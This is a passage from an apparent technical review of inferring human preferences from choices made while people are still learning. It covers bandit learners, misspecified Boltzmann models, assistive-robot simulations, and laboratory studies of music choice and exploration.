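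The limit is most restrictive for good learners. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) points out that because such learners try an inferior option a number of times that grows only like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, the limit falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. Going from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million lowers it by less than a third. For two options, Guo and colleagues state the trade-off in terms of regret, the learner's losses along the way. The larger the regret, the more accurately an observer can estimate the worse option's value.

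Exploration is not enough unless it responds to what the learner finds. Guo and colleagues give the example of explore-then-commit, a strategy that picks at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then sticks with the option that has the best average. Its regret per round vanishes, so it counts as competent learning. But the random picks don't depend on the payoffs, and afterwards the learner chooses only one option, so the record of choices looks much the same whether the other option was worse by 0.2 or by 0.6.

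A preference learner with the settled-chooser model would still estimate a difference in value between the options. With two options and $T=10{,}000$, the random phase lasts about 464 rounds, so the loser is chosen about 232 times and the winner about 9,768 times. From these counts, the Boltzmann formula gives a difference in value of $3.7/\beta$. Over a million rounds, the same strategy gives $5.3/\beta$. Both estimates depend entirely on the length of the random phase and not on the loser's actual value.

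### How counts mislead

Many learning strategies respond to payoffs, and for these the choice counts rank the options correctly. But the distances inferred between options can still be wrong, as one standard strategy shows.

A learner using upper confidence bounds scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version Guo and colleagues use as their baseline, an option tried $n$ times has a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, with natural logarithms and payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner always takes the option with the highest score. An untested option has a large bonus, so the learner tries it, and each try shrinks the bonus.

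Take an option that falls short of the best one by $D$. By late in the run, the learner has tried the best option so often that its bonus is close to zero. The inferior option gets another try only while its bonus makes up for its shortfall, so the tries stop at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}=D,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n=\frac{2\log T}{D^2}$$

Nearly all of the other rounds go to the best option, which therefore has a count close to $T$. Now let a preference learner with the settled-chooser model read the same counts. It infers a shortfall of

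$$\hat D=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{n_{\text{best}}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln T-\ln(2\ln T)+2\ln D\Big)$$

The inferred shortfall grows with $T$, even though the person's values stay the same. The true shortfall appears only inside a logarithm, where doubling $D$ adds $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4, whatever $D$ was.

Suppose there are three options, two of which fall short of the best by 0.2 and 0.4. These are the results with $\beta=1$:

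| Rounds | Tries at shortfall 0.2 | Tries at shortfall 0.4 | Inferred shortfalls | Inferred ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 115 | 3.02 and 4.41 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 173 | 7.28 and 8.66 | 1.19 | 2 |

These illustrative approximations ignore chance variation and treat the best option's bonus as zero. With the bonus included, the ratio drops to about 1.35 at 10,000 rounds and is still 1.19 at a million. Fitting a different $\beta$ wouldn't correct the ratio, because $\beta$ divides both inferred shortfalls. With more data the ratio approaches 1, which would mean that the person dislikes both inferior options equally.

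Such an error can change what an assistant does. The middle option's true value is halfway between those of the best and the worst, so the person would choose a gamble between those two over the middle option only if the chance of the worst was below 50 percent. An assistant using the values inferred from a million rounds would accept the gamble with up to an 84 percent chance of the worst.

Guo and colleagues found that inverting the count formula to estimate $D$ as a constant times $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ also fails if the observer doesn't know the details of the strategy. The theory linking counts to shortfalls holds only up to a constant factor, which can differ between options, so the error may not shrink even as the record grows.

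Their own estimators use the timing of the choices. Some learners work by elimination, trying all the surviving options in turn and dropping one for good when it is clearly behind. The moment of dropping is informative because the evidence against the option has just become strong enough. If a learner with a horizon of 10,000 rounds drops an option after its 400th try, the estimated shortfall is twice the bonus at that point, or about 0.43. For the learner with upper confidence bounds, the useful moment is the last time they tried the option before going back to their favourite. The two scores were nearly equal then, so the difference between the bonuses nearly matches the difference between the averages. The error of these estimates is close to the theoretical limit and shrinks to zero as the record grows. An observer who doesn't know the exact size of the bonus can still recover the shortfalls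 up to a common scale. They can tell, for example, that one option falls short by twice as much as another, a ratio that the Boltzmann reading got wrong. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for a learner whose options share features that determine their payoffs.

However, the observer has to know which strategy the learner is using. That assumption is reasonable for an automated experiment on battery charging, one of the applications Guo and colleagues tested, but much less so for a person choosing restaurants.

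Petriconi and colleagues relax the requirement by recovering the learner's current beliefs about how far the options differ, rather than the true differences. In their view, choices can reveal nothing else about payoffs without further information. For the diner who gave up on B after one bad meal, they would try to recover the estimate of 1/3 and make no claim about how good B is. Their method covers a family of strategies that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the learner's beliefs and uncertainty. The observer need not know the exact strategy, but does need a good estimate of the probability of each choice in each round, which a single sequence of choices may not supply.

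The method also breaks down as the learner settles, because once one option has nearly all the probability, very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. The Boltzmann formula has the same weakness. With $\beta=1$, choosing an option 1 percent of the time implies a shortfall of 4.6, and choosing it 0.1 percent of the time implies 6.9. A small error in the estimated probability therefore becomes a large error in the estimated belief. For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues restrict the method to rounds in which the learner is still visibly undecided, and a quick learner has few such rounds.

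### How wrong can a model of the person be?

Learning is only one way people depart from the settled-chooser model, and some theorems cover wrong models of any kind. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but fits the Boltzmann model to somebody who behaves differently. They ask when the observer's conclusions are still correct.

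The Boltzmann model identifies the best option exactly when the person, whatever their values, takes the best option more often than any other. The theorem also requires that every option has some chance of being taken, though Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without this requirement. Taking the best option most often is a lenient condition, which the learner with upper confidence bounds meets in the long run but the diner stuck at A does not.

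The whole ordering comes out right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational for some value of $\beta$. The ordering includes every mixture of options, such as a coin flip between the best and the worst, so the learner in the table fails the test even though the counts put the three options in the right order. A model that assumes perfect choice does worse still, and fails under any departure from that assumption. These theorems treat behaviour as a fixed set of probabilities, so they apply to a learner only after the probabilities have settled, not in the early rounds.

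Skalse and Abate also consider tasks in which choices have uncertain consequences. Almost any standard model can go wrong in these tasks if the observer assumes one set of consequences and the person plans with another. For example, the observer may assume everybody knows that the bus takes twenty minutes, while the commuter believes it takes an hour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that, in principle, an arbitrarily small mistake about the consequences, or about how heavily the person discounts the future, can produce a large error in the inferred values.

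A tiny mistake about probabilities can have a large effect. Suppose the observer assumes that the bus is late on 10 percent of mornings, and a commuter gains 900 points when it is late and loses 100 when it is on time. Under that assumption the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the observer cannot distinguish this commuter from one who doesn't care about lateness. But if the bus is in fact late on 11 percent of mornings, the commuter gains an average of 10 points a trip. If the payoffs were a thousand times larger, the gain would be 10,000. The theorem describes the worst case; real commuters don't have values like these, and an observer who rules them out in advance avoids this particular problem.

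*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains a pessimistic result and a more hopeful one. The pessimistic result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any finite record and any model of the driver, there is a possible true driver who differs from the model by as little as one likes but whose values are very far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues construct this driver by raising the probability of exactly the angles in the record, in spikes too narrow to affect overall behaviour. They consider such a driver contrived and unlikely in practice.

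The hopeful result assumes that choice probabilities respond smoothly to values, in the technical sense of strong log-concavity with a constant $c$. The expected squared error in the inferred values is then at most $2/c$ times the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the actual probabilities of the person's actions with those the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters.

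This is reassuring only where the model is nearly right. In the settled-chooser model with a 5 percent slip rate, the divergence is about 0.05 a week for a diner who has found the better restaurant and always goes there. For a diner stuck at the worse one, the model gives each week's choice a probability of 5 percent, so the divergence is about 3.0 a week, some sixty times as large, for as long as the diner keeps going there. Mistakes about learning are large errors in the model of the person, so a bound that grows in proportion to the error guarantees little about them.

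More recent work has not changed this picture much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that, within limits, assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred values. It also proves a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, provided some set of values close to their own would explain what they do. The commuter's behaviour is explained by the values of someone who prefers driving, which may be far from the commuter's own.

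In general, we can't learn both what a person values and how they make decisions from their behaviour alone, without assuming a model of how they decide. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann. Many combinations of values and decision rules fit any given behaviour equally well, and a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right one. A regular at restaurant A might be a settled chooser who likes A, or a greedy learner who would have liked B and had one bad meal there. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes first collecting behaviour on tasks where the person's values are already known, and learning from those tasks how behaviour relates to value.

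## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

A researcher can measure how often a preference learner misreads people who are still learning only by knowing what those people value and how they learn. Giles and Chan (2020) point out in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that nobody knows either of these things about real people, so they tested simulated people instead. In a simulation, the researcher specifies a person's values and learning rule, has a program make the choices, gives the record of those choices to a preference learner, and compares its estimate with the true values.

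### What five choices reveal

Chan and colleagues simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option pays one point with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The program draws the four probabilities afresh for each run, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The simulated people follow one of five learning rules:

- The ε-greedy learner takes the option with the best average so far 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random.
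- The win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats a choice that paid and switches at random after one that didn't.
- The Thompson-sampling learner picks each option with the probability, given the payoffs so far, that it is the best one.
- The upper-credible-limit learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value, then chooses among the totals with some randomness.
- The Gittins-index learner follows the optimal rule for someone who counts each round 10 percent less than the one before.

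For comparison, they added a settled chooser who knows all four probabilities and picks at random 10 percent of the time.

A preference learner used the first five choices, but not the payoffs, to compute a posterior over the four probabilities, once with the correct model of the person and once with the settled-chooser model. The score is the logarithm of the posterior's density at the true values. Before any choices, the density is 1 everywhere, so the score is zero. The score is positive if the choices moved the estimate towards the truth and negative if they moved it away.

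| Person | Score with the correct model | Score with the settled-chooser model |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Settled chooser | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The scores are in natural logarithms, so a score of 0.49 means the posterior gives the true values about 1.6 times as much weight as the prior did, and −0.23 means about 0.8 times as much. The settled-chooser model scores worse for all five learners and below zero for three of them.

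The problem is clearest with the Thompson-sampling and upper-credible-limit learners. Their first five choices contain almost no information about their preferences, because they are still trying things out more or less at random. A preference learner with the correct model therefore stays close to its prior after those choices, whereas one with the settled-chooser model reaches a firm conclusion that is often wrong.

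These scores probably understate the overconfidence. A win-stay-lose-shift learner chooses the same option five times in a row in one record out of five, and in three eighths of those records the option is not the best of the four. So 7.5 percent of all records show the same inferior option five times. The settled chooser picks the best option 92.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time, a ratio of 37. For those records, the settled-chooser model therefore gives odds of $37^5$, or about 69 million to one, in favor of the inferior option over the best one.

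Each such record scores about −16.7, which lowers the average by 1.25. No record can score more than $\ln 4$, or 1.39, because a settled chooser's behaviour depends only on which of the four options is best. An exact average for this learner could therefore be at most about 0.03, but the published figure is 0.13. Chan and colleagues estimated their posteriors by random sampling, which presumably made the extreme scores less extreme. The published figure for the settled chooser, 1.55, is also above the maximum of 1.39. The ranking of the two models is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

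### When a robot acts on its estimate

A poor estimate can still be good enough to act on, so Chan and colleagues also tested robots in the assistive bandit, where the robot can overrule the person's proposals but never sees the payoffs. They trained a separate neural network as the robot for each of the six kinds of person. They paired every robot with every kind of person and recorded how many points the person gained or lost compared with choosing alone. Someone who always took the best option would collect 40 points on average over the 50 rounds.

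| Person | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Settled chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
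| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Settled chooser | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The ε-greedy person gains 2.13 points with a robot that models them correctly. With a robot that assumes their choices are settled, they lose 3.95 points, about a tenth of the possible total. The second robot leaves four of the five learners worse off than having no robot.

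These losses come from giving the robot to someone who is still learning, not from bad training. A settled chooser picks at random in one round out of ten and loses an average of 0.3 points each time, or 1.5 points over 50 rounds. The robot was intended for such a person, and it recovers 1.46 of those points.

The upper-credible-limit learner is the exception and gains 1.28 points from the same robot. This is surprising because the settled-chooser model had its worst score, −0.30, for this learner. One likely reason is that this learner's choices are still quite random even after it has learned which option is good. A robot that filters out slips removes much of that randomness, which could outweigh the damage from its early mistakes. The right model still does nearly twice as well, with a gain of 2.43.

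A robot that treats a person as a learner can still leave them worse off than no robot if it assumes the wrong learning rule. The table contains 20 such mismatched pairings. The person does better than with no robot in only nine of them, and better than with the settled-chooser robot in 16. In the four where the person does worse than with the settled-chooser robot, three involve the robot built for the Gittins-index learner. The win-stay-lose-shift learner, for example, loses 2.21 points with it, against 1.97 with the settled-chooser robot. In the fourth, a robot that expects win-stay-lose-shift turns the upper-credible-limit learner's gain of 1.28 into a loss of 1.19.

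The Gittins-index robot also does badly with the Gittins-index learner, who loses 0.71 points. Copying every proposal would have lost no points, so the robot's training must have fallen short. The robot is therefore a poor test of the effect of a wrong learner model. Small differences elsewhere in the table may not mean much either. For instance, the upper-credible-limit learner does slightly better with the Thompson-sampling robot than with its own robot.

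The ε-greedy robot would be a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know the person's learning rule. It helps every kind of person except the Gittins-index learner, who chooses so well alone that none of the robots helps. An ε-greedy person is helped only by this robot and loses points with each of the others.

Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other arrangements. In one, the person and the robot take turns choosing. In the other, the robot decides each round whether to choose or let the person choose, and learns about the person only when it lets them choose. In both, a robot that ignored learning did worse than no assistance in almost every case. In the second arrangement, a robot trained with learners tends to go through three stages: it tries the options on the person's behalf so that the person gets a good idea of each, then watches what the person picks, then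 sticks with that. A robot trained with settled choosers skips the first stage because it assumes the person has nothing to find out.

### Treating a learner as settled in a grid

Giles and Chan simulated a task with several steps instead of a bandit problem. A person crosses a grid of 5 by 5 squares, but doesn't always move in the intended direction. One square is a hole, and two others contain rewards worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points each, so there are 25 possible combinations of rewards. The preference learner receives the squares the person visits and the moves the person makes, and infers from them which combination is the true one. It starts by assigning each combination a probability of 4 percent.

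The simulated learner estimates how good each move is from each square. The estimates all start at zero, and the learner updates them after each trip across the grid. It chooses moves using the Boltzmann formula. To model this learner correctly, the preference learner runs 25 imaginary learners, one for each combination of rewards. After each trip, it calculates how likely each imaginary learner was to make the observed moves, and adjusts the probabilities of the 25 combinations accordingly. It then updates each imaginary learner's estimates using the rewards that the same trip would have brought under that learner's combination.

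After 181 trips, a preference learner that treated this learner as settled assigned the true combination a probability barely above 4 percent, averaged over 150 runs, so the demonstrations had barely helped. The average does not show whether the preference learner stayed unsure or became confident in wrong answers, since being certain and right in one run out of 25 would also give 4 percent. Confident wrong answers seem more likely, because the settled-chooser model counts every move in the 181 trips as new evidence.

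Giles and Chan found that the earliest trips misled the preference learner most. Later trips were individually more informative, because by then the simulated person behaved more like the settled person assumed in the model. This supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them, though the later trips did not correct the overall estimate, which still included the early ones.

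The preference learner did just as badly when it made the opposite mistake and assumed that a settled person was still learning. The true combination again ended up barely above 4 percent. In the robot experiment, four of the five robots built for learners helped a settled chooser somewhat, but they only had to find the best option. The preference learner in the grid had to find the size of both rewards, which takes a much more accurate model of how the person chooses.

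A partly wrong learner model did much better than the settled-chooser model. Giles and Chan varied a number λ that controls how the person learns from a trip. When λ is 0, the person judges each move by its immediate reward and how promising the next square looks, and when λ is 1, by everything collected up to the end of the trip. When the person's λ was 0.5, a preference learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 percent, five times the prior. Only the most mismatched pairs of true and assumed λ did about as badly as the settled-chooser model.

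This result is more encouraging than those for robots that assumed the wrong learning rule, but the errors in the assumptions were also smaller. Changing λ alters only how fast and how far a reward affects earlier moves, and the preference learner always knew the right β. By contrast, mistaking a win-stay-lose-shift learner for a Gittins-index one gets nearly everything about the person's choices wrong.

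### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan also found that watching a correctly modelled learner can reveal more than watching an expert. In their simplest example, button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ each gives the other fruit. The observer sees which button the person presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit the person likes.

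Suppose the person values the liked fruit at +1 and the other at −1, with $\beta=1$. A settled chooser who likes apples presses A because it is more likely to give one. The expected values of the buttons differ by $2(1-2\epsilon)$, so each press multiplies the odds by $e^{2(1-2\epsilon)}$. This factor is about 5 if the machine gives the wrong fruit one time in ten, and about 1.5 if it does so four times in ten. If both buttons are equally likely to give either fruit, the choice of button doesn't matter and the observer learns nothing from it.

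Now suppose the person has never used the machine and judges each button by what it has given so far. The first press is random, so the observer learns nothing from it. If an apple comes out and the person likes apples, that button seems worth +1 and the other seems worth 0, so the person presses the same button again 73 percent of the time. A person who dislikes apples does so 27 percent of the time. Seeing the same button pressed again therefore multiplies the odds that the person likes apples by about 2.7, whatever $\epsilon$ is. The expert's choices reveal more when the machine is reliable, but the learner's reveal more when it is unreliable, because the learner reacts even to fruit that the machine gave out at random.

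Three larger simulations gave the same mixed result. In the first, Giles and Chan constructed four sets of rewards that produce identical behaviour in an expert, so watching the expert can never raise the probability of any set above 25 percent. With $\beta=5$, watching a learner for 500 trips raised the probability of the true set close to certainty. In the second, on the 5 by 5 grid, the learner revealed more than the expert when $\beta$ was 2, but the expert revealed more when $\beta$ was 10 and slips were rare. The third used small, randomly generated tasks. A single trip by the learner usually revealed less than one by the expert, but the learner's trips together revealed more, in most cases within the first 30.

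Giles and Chan explain this as a difference in the questions that the expert and the learner answer. The expert keeps answering the same question, which is how best to do the task. By changing their behaviour, the learner answers many smaller questions about whether each thing that just happened was welcome.

The observer must be able to see what just happened. In these simulations, the observer sees the fruit and has to infer only how the person felt about it. A preference learner with a list of restaurant visits doesn't know which meals were good. Chan and colleagues studied this harder problem, and in their table the settled chooser's score of 1.55 is higher than any learner's.

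Some learners reveal much more about their preferences than others, even to a robot that can't see the outcomes of their choices. Chan and colleagues measured how much 12 versions of their learners revealed about the best option in the first five rounds, and compared this with each learner's regret when a robot helped. The correlation was −0.82, so learners that revealed more tended to be easier to help. The more predictable learners generally revealed more. Win-stay-lose-shift, whose next choice reveals the last payoff, finished with a regret of 3.5 when assisted by the right robot, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

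Guo and colleagues measured how much the observer gains from the learner's losses. They simulated a learner with two options worth 1 and 0.5 on average, and varied how much it explored by changing its bonus for uncertainty. With the estimator that is given the learner's strategy, the average squared error was inversely proportional to the learner's regret, so a learner who lost twice as much gave an estimate with half the squared error. They also tested the estimator on 20 ways of charging a battery, with lifetimes based partly on real measurements. It estimated the lifetimes from the order of the experiments alone, and the estimates improved as the record grew.

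### People with false beliefs

In all of these simulations, learners gradually correct their mistakes through experience. The commuter's false belief about the bus, however, doesn't change while the observer is watching. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated people who moved around a grid with a similarly fixed, false belief about what the controls did.

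A standard method that assumed these people had correct beliefs about the controls failed to recover their goals. Reddy and colleagues first watched them do tasks with known goals and used their mistakes to infer what they believed about the controls. With those beliefs in the model, the same method recovered their goals on new tasks. Inferring the beliefs and goals together worked better than guessing but much worse than this two-stage approach.

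*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a similar simulation in which two people want a robot to reach the same place, but only one believes the robot can move through walls. Each compares short pieces of the robot's route, counting both the reward along the way and how promising the end point looks given their beliefs. A model that keeps these two parts separate can recover the person's goal even if their beliefs are false.

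Both examples attribute the error to the person's beliefs rather than their goal, which is the right way to treat the commuter. They also depend on extra information or structure. A transport app probably has no data from trips where what the commuter wanted was already known.

### More recent simulations

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested new methods for learning from learners, so the best measurements of how much error the settled-chooser model introduces are still those from 2019 and 2020. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that learns to cross a 7 by 7 grid over 5,000 attempts. Their method divides the attempts into groups of 15, estimates the agent's behaviour in each group, and then looks for rewards that would explain how the behaviour changed from one group to the next.

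The method found the goal and the squares on the best route. A new agent trained on the inferred rewards earned an average of 57.8 points, against 57.5 for the original agent. The general shape of the rewards had begun to appear after the first 750 attempts. Sivakumar and colleagues did not run a settled-chooser method on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how much was gained by modelling the learning. Using their method also requires knowing how the agent updates its behaviour, and how fast. The method tolerated some errors in the assumed structure of the agent's neural network, but when the assumed network was twice the right size, the new agent earned only 46.9 points.

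Petriconi and colleagues tested their method for recovering a learner's current beliefs with four options, across 100 runs. In one test, they used the wrong formula to infer the learner's beliefs from its choice probabilities. The estimates were off, but the error stayed within limits, which agrees with what Giles and Chan found for λ. In this test, though, they gave the method the exact probability of every choice. In another test, the method had to estimate the probabilities, and the learner made between 500 and 2,000 choices in a row without learning from them, which few people would do when choosing restaurants.

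### How closely the learners resemble people

All of these learners are algorithms, except in a small test by Reddy and colleagues in which 12 people played a game about landing a spacecraft. The goal was known because the game sets it. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and they crashed less often when software corrected for this. This is good evidence that people act on false beliefs that an observer can infer, but the software treated those beliefs as fixed, so the test did not model how people learn.

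Simulations also leave out much of what people do. Simulated learners explore at random or to find options that might bring more reward later, but never out of curiosity, and their values don't change. They usually have only a few options and no memory of similar choices elsewhere, whereas a person choosing between two new restaurants already knows a good deal about food.

Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave their simulated learner a bias towards safe options, based on research into how people judge risks. The robot knew the exact form of the bias and could see what kind of outcome each choice brought, but not how much the learner valued it. In a problem where the risky option was better, the biased learner averaged 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with the robot, while an unbiased learner averaged 100.4. The gain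 from the robot was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). In a problem where the safe option was better, the robot lowered the average from 161.4 to 159.2, because the bias had been helping the learner. Even an accurate model of how somebody chooses may therefore bring little benefit.

Of the learners that Chan and colleagues simulated, the upper-credible-limit rule is the most likely to resemble people, since earlier researchers had used it to model human choices in bandit problems. It was also the only learner that benefited from a robot with the settled-chooser model. If most people choose like that, the early mistakes may harm them less than the robot helps by filtering out their slips. If they are closer to the ε-greedy learner, the same robot would do them more harm than any other in the table. More simulations can't show which learner people resemble, because that depends on how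 people behave when they don't yet know what they like.

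## Laboratory experiments on how people choose while learning

To study how people choose before they know what they like, researchers need a record of their choices and a separate measure of how much they enjoyed the results. The economist Louis Lévy-Garboua and colleagues collected both in their Paris laboratory, where 140 people, mostly university students, each chose among four musical styles 50 times. After each choice, participants listened to a one-minute piece in that style and rated it from 1 to 10. These ratings measure experienced utility, which is how much a person enjoys an option when they have it.

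Sixty-eight participants chose among familiar styles: pop/rock, rap/R&B, classical and jazz/blues. The other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which few of them had heard before. Everyone received 15 euros regardless of their choices, so the main reason to choose carefully was that they had to listen to the music they picked. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers had a computer draw five random sets of ten tracks from each participant's session, then gave the participant a recording of the set they had rated highest.

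### What people chose and what they enjoyed

In the familiar group, pop/rock made up 40 percent of choices, rap/R&B 34 percent, classical 15 percent and jazz/blues 11 percent. A preference learner using the settled-chooser model would rate rap/R&B above classical by $0.82/\beta$ and above jazz/blues by $1.13/\beta$.

Listeners chose rap more often than classical and jazz together, but the ratings give a different order. The researchers used them to estimate a lasting taste for each style, which is the rating it would settle at after many listens. They merged classical and jazz because each had few listeners. The estimate was 5.43 for pop/rock and 5.24 for classical and jazz, with rap below both.

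This does not show that anybody chose badly, because the figures pool 68 people. If a third of them loved rap and always picked it while the rest hated it, rap would get a third of the choices and still have a low average rating, even though everyone chose what they liked.

The lasting taste also leaves out part of what people enjoyed. People tire of a style as they hear more of it, which economists call satiation. In the researchers' model, enjoyment of a style on the $n$th listen is

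$$\text{enjoyment}=\text{lasting taste}+\frac{\alpha}{1+n}$$

plus the luck of the particular track. For rap, $\alpha$ was 2.68, so the first piece was worth 1.34 points more than the lasting taste and the seventeenth only 0.15 more. Somebody who heard 17 pieces of rap, the average number, enjoyed them about 0.4 points more than the lasting taste suggests. The researchers found no reliable decline for classical and jazz. If rap's lasting taste was less than 0.4 points behind, people may have enjoyed the rap they heard just as much.

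Another problem is that people rated only the styles they chose. A student who already knew they disliked jazz could avoid it for all 50 rounds and never rate it, which would make jazz look more popular than it is.

Comparing the ratings with people's listening habits before the experiment comes closer to testing preference inference. Participants had reported how often they listened to each style on a four-level scale, and the researchers converted those answers into expected ratings. People liked classical and jazz more than expected and pop/rock less. The conversion assumes that people listen most to what they expect to enjoy most, which is a revealed-preference reading, and here it predicted the wrong ratings. But similar errors would also appear if the habit scale were simply imprecise, because extreme values on a noisy measure tend to be followed by more moderate ones. Average ratings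 of the unfamiliar styles did not differ significantly from the expected ones.

In the unfamiliar group, the choice counts did match participants' preferences in one respect. Participants started out nearly indifferent among the four regions and ended up choosing Asian music, which they also liked least, the least often, 18 percent of the time.

### Exploration, boredom and noise

For each round, the researchers estimated which style each participant expected to enjoy most, starting from the participant's listening habits and updating on the ratings. They estimated that participants chose a different style 44.7 percent of the time when the styles were familiar and 61.5 percent when they were unfamiliar. Someone choosing at random among four styles would do so 75 percent of the time.

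They attribute these departures to exploration, but the model represents exploration as a random number added to each style's expected enjoyment. That number includes the effect of anything the rest of the model cannot explain, such as passing moods and careless clicks. It also includes some boredom, because the satiation formula counts all past listens and does not let a style's appeal recover after a break. Someone who returns to rap after ten rounds of jazz because rap sounds fresh again would therefore count as exploring.

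The fruit-buying game described earlier gives a rough idea of how much of this could be noise. Delaney and colleagues set the fruits' values themselves, and participants had no reason to explore in the last round because they had no future purchases to make. Even so, 35 percent of participants in the 10-round version and 31 percent in the 20-round version did not buy the combination that looked best on the information they had. In the first round, 57 and 58 percent did not. More than half of the first-round departures could therefore have had nothing to do with exploration, although some of the last-round departures may reflect attitudes to risk rather than noise.

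In the music experiment, the way choices changed over time is better evidence of learning. The random component halved about every 13 rounds with unfamiliar styles and about every 19 with familiar ones, which is equivalent to $\beta$ doubling over the same periods in the Boltzmann formula. A settled chooser with a constant slip rate would not show this pattern. The random component also started between 1.8 and 3.8 times larger for the unfamiliar styles, depending on the version of the model. However, all six versions compared describe someone who learns, so we can't tell from the comparison how well a model of a settled chooser who gets bored would fit.

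The researchers also measured how concentrated each person's choices were by summing the squares of the four styles' shares. This sum is 0.25 for someone who divides their choices equally and 1 for someone who always picks the same style. In the unfamiliar group, the sum averaged 0.29 over the first 12 rounds and 0.37 after that. In the familiar group, it rose from 0.42 to 0.54 and then stayed about level.

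Random picking would average 0.31 over 12 rounds, because chance alone makes the shares uneven. The unfamiliar group's 0.29 is lower, so these people spread their early choices more evenly than chance would. They may have been working through the styles in turn or avoiding repetition. The model includes only random exploration, so it doesn't account for this pattern.

For the same reason, it is hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that almost half of the unfamiliar group chose at random throughout. They base it on the even spread of those participants' choices, but people who rotate through the styles, or who like all four about equally, would also spread their choices evenly. The styles may also have been hard to tell apart. Three judges who sorted the unfamiliar tracks by region matched the intended region only 53 to 61 percent of the time, whereas judges who sorted the familiar tracks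 by style were right 88 to 97 percent of the time.

One listen is also weak evidence about a whole style. Ratings of familiar tracks within the same style had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A person whose two favourite styles differ by half a point would have to hear about 39 tracks of each before the typical error in the comparison fell to half a point. A year of someone's listening history may therefore still reflect considerable uncertainty about which of their close favourites they prefer.

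In the familiar group, people who spread their early choices more widely gave higher ratings overall than those who spread them less, 5.68 against 5.43, but in the unfamiliar group both averaged 4.87. An earlier account of the project in Research Features, a magazine of research profiles, reported that satisfaction rose steadily with exploration, which fits only the familiar group. Participants chose how much to explore, so the difference in the familiar group may be due to the kind of person who explores rather than to exploring.

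Personality seemed to matter in this experiment. People with the highest scores for openness to experience had exploration rates 3.4 times those of people with the lowest scores when the music was familiar, and 5 times when it was not. But *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) found no link between personality and model-based exploration in bandit tasks, so a recommender could not safely use a personality score to estimate how much of someone's listening is exploration.

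### Choosing information when there is time to use it

A person may pick African music to learn about it or because they like it, and the music experiment cannot fully separate these motives. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task to separate them. Participants play many short games, each with two slot machines that pay points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. Everyone is trying to collect points, so the researchers know what the participants value.

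The experimenters dictate the first four plays of each game. In some games they make the participant play one machine three times and the other once, so that the participant knows less about the second machine. The participant then gets either one free choice or six. The experimenters compare only the first free choice, because at that point participants have seen the same kind of evidence in both versions and only the number of choices left differs.

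One machine often looks better than the other, but this is equally true of short and long games, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The short games also provide a baseline for each person, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out. Some people are drawn to unknown options and others avoid them, and that tendency should affect both kinds of game. If people pick the less-known machine more often in long games, when six choices remain, they are probably making the extra picks to gain information.

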